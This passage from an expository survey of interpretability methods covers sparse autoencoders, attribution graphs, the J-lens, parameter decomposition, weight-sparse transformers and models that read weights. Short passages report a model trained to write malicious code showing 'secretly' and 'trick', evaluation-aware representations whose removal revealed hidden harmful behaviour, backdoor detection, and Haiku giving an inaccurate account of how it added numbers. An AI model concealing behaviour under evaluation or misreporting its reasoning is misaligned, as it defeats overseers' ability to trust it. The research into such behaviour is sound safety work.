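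Testing a neuron's description only on ordinary text leaves another gap. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), points out that people wanted to understand these models mainly because they behaved unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's description should therefore predict what happens in those situations better than reading the prompt would. The post proposes testing on random gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, rare tokens that make some models behave strangely, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Pomerleau's self-driving network would have passed any test on roads with grass beside them, and a description that holds up on ordinary web pages could fail in the same way on a jailbreak.

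## Features and attribution graphs in Claude models: reading activations

Researchers who accepted superposition turned from studying neurons to using sparse autoencoders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used them on an especially large scale. By 2025, its researchers were using a related method to trace how a commercial model reached particular answers.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

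A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations at one point in the model, x, and tries to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, or feature, and the f in front of it is that feature's activation on the current input. The b is a constant list of numbers. To get each f, the autoencoder multiplies x by a list of weights, adds up the products with a bias, and turns any negative result into zero. Training adjusts all these weights, biases and directions to reduce

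loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and each direction has length 1. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part charges a price, λ, for every unit of feature activation, so it usually pays to use few features.

Suppose the dictionary contains the three arrows for cat, car and tulip from the previous section, 120° apart, and the activation is (0.5, 0.87), the sum of cat and car. One unit of cat and one of car rebuild it exactly. Two units of cat, two of car and one of tulip also rebuild it exactly, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The penalty is 2λ for the first combination and 5λ for the second, so it favours the correct one.

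The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate cat and car, because with λ = 0.1 the loss is lowest when each has an activation of 0.9. If the dictionary had a fourth direction for "cat with car", one feature could replace two and roughly halve the loss. A dictionary can therefore gain an entry because it lowers the loss, even if the model never treats that combination as a single thing.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

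Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. Anthropic called the work the "first ever detailed look" inside a production-grade language model.

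The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge. It also fires strongly on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It fires strongly on pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

A later edition of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), reports that the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural activation. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public try a version of the model with the feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), when asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about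 a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

The demonstration shows that the direction can steer the model's output towards the bridge, but it is weaker evidence about the feature's role in processing ordinary text, which never produces an activation ten times the maximum. Weak activations are also much less specific, and occur for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming features after their strongest examples "gives a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That reply is more reasonable if the feature is used to steer the model than if it is used as a detector.

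The evidence is stronger for a feature that represents errors in computer code. It fires when the variable "right" is misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling appears in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs. When the researchers turned it up on a correct program, the model produced a false error message. When they turned it strongly negative on a faulty program, the model predicted the output that the program would have given without the fault. These tests rule out some simpler labels, such as "typing mistake", but they do not show that the feature covers every kind of coding error. The researchers suspect that many features together do so.

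### From features to attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder can show that a concept is present halfway through a model, but not how the earlier layers computed it or what the later ones do with it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to follow the computation. While an autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. In the paper's version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million features.

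They then build an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what on a single prompt:

1. Replace the MLPs. Transcoder features take over from the MLP neurons, while the model keeps its own attention layers.
2. Correct the errors. For the chosen prompt, the researchers calculate the gap between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as an "error node". They also hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, because the corrections force it to.
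3. Trace the influences. With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is its activation times a constant. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a constant of 1.5 links it to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 3. If everything else contributes 2.5, the total is 5.5, and the graph predicts that removing "Texas" would reduce it to 2.5.
4. Prune. A program removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.
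5. Test. They suppress or add features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The last step checks mechanistic faithfulness, since a transcoder could predict an MLP's outputs well and still compute them in a different way.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce. *ADAG* (2026) introduces a program that groups and describes the parts of such graphs,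 and tests it on questions of the same kind.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The answer is 95 because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, only 3 away, while the next closest, 85, is 7 away.

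The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised table. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and fires if the total passes a threshold. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the four contributions total more than twice the threshold. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions in different pairs, so the feature must also fire for at least one of them. A feature that reads the two numbers directly therefore can't respond to every sum of 5 without also responding to some sum of 4 or 6. The same argument explains why a single unit cannot compute exclusive-or.

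Interventions mostly supported the graph. When the researchers reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path changed while the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The two paths are clearly separate, but the graph does not predict exactly what happens when one is disrupted. The answer 98 suggested that the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By that reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

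Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in school. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same kinds of features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to add through a separate process. In Lipton's terms, the reply is a post hoc explanation, and it describes the wrong mechanism.

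The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In one academic citation, it was active just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume dates from 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the right year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is some of the best evidence in either paper, because it confirms a specific prediction in a setting far from the original prompt.

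Arithmetic also let the researchers check their labels unusually well, because they could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Before this check, they had made numerous mistakes, such as concluding from examples of ordinary text alone that the feature for 6 plus 9 was for any sum ending in 5. Similar mistakes would be much harder to notice for a concept such as "harmful request", because nobody can list every possible input for it.

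The researchers used the same method to find signs of planning in poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 other poems, the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half the poems they studied. They could not tell whether Haiku did not plan the rest or the transcoder lacked the necessary features.

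### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs explain only a small part of what the model did.

Some of the rest is in the error nodes. In Haiku, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. Ameisen and colleagues also ran the replacement for a smaller 18-layer model without corrections. On a test that excluded easy predictions, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original model's only half the time. In one example, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers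 could not trace what had led to the refusal. A safety team would most want to explain a model's response to unusual prompts like this one, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is least likely to help with them.

Attention is a larger gap. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this makes the graphs "essentially useless". If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that attention found the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the option marked B but omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

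The interventions are less strict tests than they may appear, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, held attention patterns fixed, and reported the layer where the change had the greatest effect. In a broader test, a graph's estimate of how much one feature influenced another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the results were fairly similar one layer later but diverged substantially after several more, so a graph is more trustworthy for short chains of influence than for long ones.

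The transcoder can also make a computation look simpler than it is. On a puzzle about capital cities, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The version that Ameisen and colleagues preferred merged this interaction into a few features near the start. If the original model does contain the longer interaction, the shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents how the model works.

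### The J-lens

A 2026 method avoids training a dictionary at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used on neurons. It picks out the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, Anthropic's researchers used backpropagation to measure how a small change in the residual stream would alter the final layer at the same position and every later one. They averaged these slopes over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. The readout for an activation h is then

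word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the result, W is the model's own table for turning the final residual stream into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The lens in effect replaces all the remaining layers with one average linear step. Slopes from a single prompt would reflect how the model was using a concept in that prompt, so averaging across prompts identifies the words the activation makes more likely in general.

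In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens readout included "arithmetic" in early layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" later still. The model wrote only the sentence about the painting. Someone had to study many examples before naming the original Golden Gate feature, whereas the J-lens produces words immediately.

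Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its title from a theory in neuroscience that a small part of the brain's activity enters a shared "workspace", where many processes can use it and people can report it. The paper introduces the comparison by contrasting a mental image or a deliberate plan with the unnoticed adjustment of one's posture. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

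The researchers call the part of an activation that a few J-lens directions can reproduce its J-space component. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. To see what it does, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they replaced either the J-space component of its representation of that item or the rest of the representation with the corresponding part for another item. Replacing the J-space component moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest, which contained about 93% of the variance, did so in only 5%.

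That contrast is partly a result of the method, since the researchers chose the J-lens directions for their effect on words and then tested them on a task about producing a word. The paper's other results are less circular. For example, when the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In a set of commentaries on the research by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda describes replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model.

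The lens is useful for safety testing. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, it displayed "secretly" and "trick". During some evaluations, it displayed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations sometimes caused harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

A word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model is not using the concept. When a passage called for a past-tense verb, the model used the past tense correctly even though "past" was missing from the readout. The word appeared only when the question was about the time of the events. The standard lens also covers only concepts that fit into one token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

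### Untrained networks and simple classifiers

One objection is that researchers can find readable features even in a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, cites work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable autoencoder features in transformers with random weights. Méloux and colleagues also ran their own experiment, training a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The classifier did much better than guessing at every layer. But when they repeated the test on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, they could not statistically distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. In a second test, on parts of speech, they found a difference only in the middle layers.

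These results make sense because a random network still produces different activations for different words. An autoencoder or a classifier can detect these differences, and a person can give them a sensible name. The name then describes the text more than anything the network learned. So a list of examples that all mention bridges is poor evidence by itself that the network learned anything about bridges.

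The best results from Claude rest on interventions as well as feature names. An untrained network cannot work out that Austin is the capital of Texas, so swapping two of its features could not reliably turn a correct "Austin" into a correct "Sacramento". The random-network results therefore cast much more doubt on claims based on what activates a feature than on these interventions. Interventions still leave the problem that several routes can lead to the same answer, as in Yavuz's riddles. Changing the Texas features shows that one route runs through them, but the graph includes another. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network as a check. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the usual 5% significance level.

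The other dispute is whether autoencoders are useful. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear classifiers, trained directly on a model's activations, detected harmful requests better than classifiers that used autoencoder features. The difference was clearest on kinds of requests missing from the training data. The team then made autoencoders a lower priority. Some months later, its leaders set out the broader turn to practical problems described in the previous section. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on more than 100 datasets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders, even when labelled examples were scarce or contained mistakes.

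*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. If a dictionary of millions of features detects harmful requests less well than a classifier that takes minutes to train, it has not met that standard for this task.

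The main reply is that a classifier can find only what someone has thought to label. Researchers found a feature that responds to coding errors in three languages, and a table entry that helps to date journal articles, without looking for either. Anthropic has continued to work on autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as a valuable tool and presents a new variant. The evidence favours the simple classifier for detecting a known problem. The case for autoencoders is stronger when auditors don't know what they are looking for, but such successes are harder to count, and a few good discoveries don't show how many things the dictionary missed.

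### Features without weights

All these methods start from activations on particular inputs. An autoencoder learns its dictionary from the text that researchers run through the model, the J-lens averages over a sample of prompts, and an attribution graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt. The graph for 36 + 59 does not show what the same weights would do with a different question.

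Ameisen and colleagues tried to find connections that hold on every input. They calculated how strongly each transcoder feature's output points in the direction that another feature detects. Most of these connections were hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them that has no effect. The connections were much easier to interpret when the researchers gave more importance to pairs that are often active together, or looked only at features the model uses to add numbers. Even then, the connections were between features of the transcoder, which substitutes for the model's MLPs, whereas methods that split the model's own weights into parts need no substitute.

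Counting pairs that are active together also misses connections in which one feature suppresses another. Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer a question, and features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, switch them off. The "can't answer" features are then inactive, so they do not appear in an ordinary attribution graph, and the two groups are seldom active together. Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so they had to suspect it existed beforehand.

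## A 67-million-parameter language model taken apart at the level of its weights

A transcoder is a substitute for a model's MLPs, so editing it does not change the model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on such a substitute makes it hard to change a model's weights with predictable results, or to tell how the model will behave on text unlike the text researchers studied.

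Their alternative, parameter decomposition, splits the model's own weights into simple pieces. The MofN method of 1993 also worked directly on weights, but it described one unit at a time. In the newer method, a piece can span many neurons or several attention heads, and the original model could run with any selection of the pieces as its weights.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

The weights between two layers form a matrix, a table that turns one list of activations into another. Parameter decomposition writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a read direction and a write direction. A piece multiplies the incoming activations by its read direction, entry by entry, adds up the products, and outputs its write direction multiplied by that total.

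Take the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (2, 3). It is the sum of two pieces, A and B:

W = (1, 1)(2, 1)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 2)ᵀ

In each piece the write direction comes first and the read direction second. As tables, A has rows (2, 1) and (2, 1), and B has rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). On the input (1, 0), A reads 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and writes (2, 2). B reads 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0 and writes nothing, so deleting B would not change the output. On the input (0, 1), A writes (1, 1) and B writes (0, 2), so deleting either would give the wrong answer.

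The same matrix can also be split by columns, into (2, 2)(1, 0)ᵀ and (1, 3)(0, 1)ᵀ. If the network only ever receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the column split is better, because each input then needs a single piece. A and B are better if it only receives (1, 0) and (1, −2), because A gives zero on (1, −2) and only B is needed, while the column split needs both its pieces. Which decomposition describes the network's method depends on the inputs the network has to handle, not just on the numbers in the matrix, so the procedure still has to run the model on text.

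### Four requirements and a lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for a decomposition:

- The pieces add up to the original weights. Whatever they miss goes into a leftover matrix, which training keeps small.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- Anyone can remove the pieces that an input does not need, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
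- Each piece is simple. Having rank one is part of this, but a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated jobs, one for positive readings and one for negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. Training therefore adds a penalty for pieces that many inputs need.

The third requirement rules out fake decompositions that would otherwise pass. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a piece for every training example. Each piece gives the model's answer on its own example, and the procedure marks it as unneeded everywhere else. One more piece makes the pieces add up to the correct total. The result reproduces the model perfectly on the training data using one piece per input, but it is only a lookup table that could be built without looking inside the model.

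A network with a single weight of 2 shows how a lookup table fails the third requirement. The network doubles its input. Suppose the training examples are 1 and 3. The lookup table splits the weight into a piece of 2 for the input 1, another piece of 2 for the input 3, and a balancing piece of −2, which add up to 2. On the input 1, the piece for 3 and the balancing piece are unneeded, and removing both leaves a weight of 2 and the right answer. But removing only the balancing piece leaves a weight of 4, so the answer is 4 instead of 2. A decomposition with one piece of 2 avoids this problem.

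The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the model's answer to one prompt and another set explains its answer to a second, the model should still answer both prompts the same way with all the pieces in both sets on. Attribution graphs of transcoder features don't guarantee this.

Nobody can test every combination of thousands of pieces, and random combinations rarely include the most damaging ones. The training program therefore searches for those with gradients. A helper network examines the model's activations and gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. The program then multiplies each piece by a factor between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 has to stay fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can be off, on or anywhere in between. The program chooses some factors at random and others adversarially,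 adjusting them step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. The whole procedure minimises

loss = β₁ · (error under adversarial removal) + β₂ · (error under random removal) + β₃ · (total importance) + β₄ · (frequency penalty) + β₅ · (size of the leftover)

where the βs set how much each part counts.

### What 10,000 pieces recover

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the table that converts tokens into activations and back, which holds the rest. The procedure allowed for up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were needed for each token.

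How much of the model's ability remained was measured by its loss and by "pretraining compute recovered". A value of 8% means the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the original did after 8% of its training.

| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
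| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 2.72 shows only that the pieces nearly add up to the original weights, which any accurate way of splitting the matrices would achieve. The last two rows test whether the procedure identified the pieces the model needs, and there the model predicts about as well as one given a tenth of the training. Adding random amounts of the supposedly unneeded pieces improves the predictions, so those pieces must be contributing something. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues could find was 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. They warn that the comparison assumes the two models were trained about equally efficiently.

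Adversarial removal, which searches for the worst combination of pieces to remove, does more damage. The researchers measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. After 20 search steps the divergence was 0.83, meaning that the tokens the original favours became roughly 2.3 times less likely on average. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, by which point the output was unrelated to the original's. The removals involved only pieces that the helper network had marked as partly or wholly unneeded, so the third requirement holds against a weak search but fails against a strong one.

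Bushnaq and colleagues do not want perfect robustness, because a thorough search can add up tiny irregularities in nearly inactive circuits. Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty when their proofs had to allow for accumulated noise in the weights. But nobody has worked out how much robustness is enough, so it is hard to say how faithful these pieces are.

Learned dictionaries tend to split one concept into ever narrower entries as they grow, and the decomposition is less prone to this. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The pieces were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, measured by how well a language model could pick out the example that didn't belong among others that activated the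 same piece. That result depends on ignoring pieces with an importance below 0.1.

### Attention and a closing bracket

Attribution graphs had taken attention patterns as given, but parameter decomposition can help explain them because it also splits the matrices that produce them. Attention compares a "query" computed at the current token with a "key" computed at each earlier one. In the model's second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights, both needed on nearly every token, that together direct attention to the most recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it. Because the mechanism was spread across heads, researchers who examined each head separately would have seen only parts of it.

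Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when they follow words like "it" or "there". Two key pieces respond to these earlier words, and the three pieces together detect phrases such as "there is". The detector sometimes makes mistakes, such as linking a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The researchers also traced how the model completes whole prompts. After "<u, v", it predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. They looked for the smallest set of pieces that could make this prediction with all the others turned off, and found a set of 14. Information about the opening bracket passes through the first layer's MLP and the third layer's attention to MLP pieces in the last two layers. Removing two of these MLP pieces from the full model cut the probability to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other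 closing symbols, such as ")", so the model still predicted a closing symbol but less reliably the one that matched the opening bracket.

This account is badly incomplete, because it fails completely when adversarially chosen amounts of the other pieces are turned back on. When the researchers required the account to withstand such choices, they got a set of 158 pieces, many of them specialised for brackets and similar symbols. In this larger set, attention in the second layer first carries forward the information that a bracket is open, which helps the third layer search for it. Removing the second layer's attention outputs at "v" from the full model lowered the probability of the closing bracket to 0.015, but the probability stayed near 1 when the researchers made the same removal with only the needed pieces on. The lenient test would therefore have led them to conclude that a step the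 model depends on was irrelevant.

The prompt "The princess lost her crown" gave a similar result. Six pieces were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model. One route carried the information that a princess is female, and another detected a verb that is likely to precede a pronoun. Adversarial removal cut the probability below 0.0005. A search that tested only random removals found 14 pieces, which failed just as badly, while the robust set had 150 pieces.

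Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects a large share of published circuits, since researchers commonly find a circuit by switching off everything else. A small circuit can predict better than the full model because it leaves out the parts that raise the probability of other answers. The bracket result supports their concern, though the robust sets are not complete either. Under adversarial removal, the 150 pieces gave "her" a probability of only 0.443.

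### Changing an emoticon by hand

If a piece affects the model in only one situation, changing its write direction should change what the model does in that situation and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)". Several pieces in the third layer's MLP were active on the first character of an emoticon but not on the same character elsewhere, such as an ordinary colon. They kept the read direction of one such piece and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

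The researchers compared the edit with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the same matrix. With 10 training examples, fine-tuning disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The edit shows that the researchers understood what the piece did, but it is not yet a better way to change a model. They had also chosen emoticons because the model had a few pieces devoted to them. But fine-tuning relied on one of those pieces too, because they used it to find the training examples. Without it, they would have needed another way to tell an emoticon's colon from an ordinary one.

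### Decomposing less of the model, or decomposing it differently

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computing power, and much of the result may be irrelevant to the question. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only what the model uses on a chosen set of inputs and leave everything else in one large catch-all part. They train on ordinary text alongside the chosen inputs, which discourages pieces that would disrupt the model on other inputs.

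They applied this to the same four-layer model and to CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. They found 1,638 pieces, using about 7% of the computing needed for the full decomposition. A model made of these pieces alone predicted CSS much as the original did, but on English it mostly repeated "the".

Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a stricter test on a 12-layer model that had memorised "np" and "pd", the conventional abbreviations for the Python libraries numpy and pandas. They found pieces specific to each abbreviation, and removing those pieces erased the abbreviation with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the write directions within two pairs of pieces, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The training had not prepared the pieces for this swap, so it is better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than the deletions are.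 They tried only these two pairs, so they are unlikely to have picked a lucky success from many failures. But a fixed abbreviation is easy to edit, and they expect knowledge about the world to be harder. If a model has several ways of doing the same task, the method may also find only one and leave the others in the catch-all part.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, changed the method so that it would work on larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues judge pieces by the model's final output, which is a weak guide to one matrix in a deep network. Cao and colleagues instead train the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, and tie each piece to a feature in the model's activations. They tested one matrix in each of three models, using the odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 0.20:

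| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The April method was therefore no better than chance, or barely better, on the two larger models, at least as Cao and colleagues ran it. Their version's training objective drops the requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and be removable in any combination. Adding the earlier method's extra terms had mixed or negative effects. The link to activations narrows the choice of pieces, but without the removal requirement their version is less protected against a decomposition that resembles the lookup table.

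Their edits were also less precise than you might expect from the scores. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces most closely linked to a feature was 6.7 times as selective for that feature as removing random pieces, but it still changed the chosen feature only about 5% as much as it changed the others.

### Training a model with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to be easier to interpret instead of taking apart an ordinary one. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made the models less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

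On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron in the first MLP becomes active on an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
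3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
4. That signal raises the score of the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues kept these few parts, fixed everything else at its average activation, and found that the model could still do the task. When they instead deleted those parts and left the rest of the model intact, its performance dropped severely.

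Another circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but in 100 tokens they average 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore fail to recognise a nested list if the list is long enough, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make it close a simple list twice. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on long lists too. These predictions are some of the best evidence for any circuit described so far, because they concern inputs on which the model gives the wrong answer.

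The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the weights more broadly. For each weight in a sample of nonzero MLP weights, they had a language model write a short rule for where in a text the weight matters. They then deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and its opposite could recover no more than 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that reliably passed on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model.

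Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description of this kind. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have begun to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. In early tests, they changed a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change back to the ordinary model, which then favoured the other kind of mark.

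### Giving the weights to a language model

A language model might be able to read weights that people cannot. This would be especially useful for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Methods based on activations need someone to supply the trigger first, but weights can be inspected without it.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to read the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When it had to compute a whole MLP at once, its accuracy stalled at 45% because it had learned a shortcut that ignored the MLP's weights. It predicted the outputs of unfamiliar networks with 99% accuracy when it did only the multiplications and ordinary code handled the other steps.

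They trained another version to answer questions about oddities in the weights, without using any networks that had backdoors. On the standard type of backdoor, it gave a network with a backdoor a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93% of the time. At a setting that caught 94% of the backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, about 1 in 22 warnings would be correct.

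General-purpose models have also worked with weights directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Takehi and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By changing 0.016% of the weights in a small language model, Astra raised that model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could once it was given their attention patterns.

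Ahmed tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could read weights without tools. He gave it all the roughly 125,000 weights of small image classifiers as text, without saying what they classified. It correctly worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. It also identified the dataset as CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that the weights into the output layer separated the animals from the vehicles.

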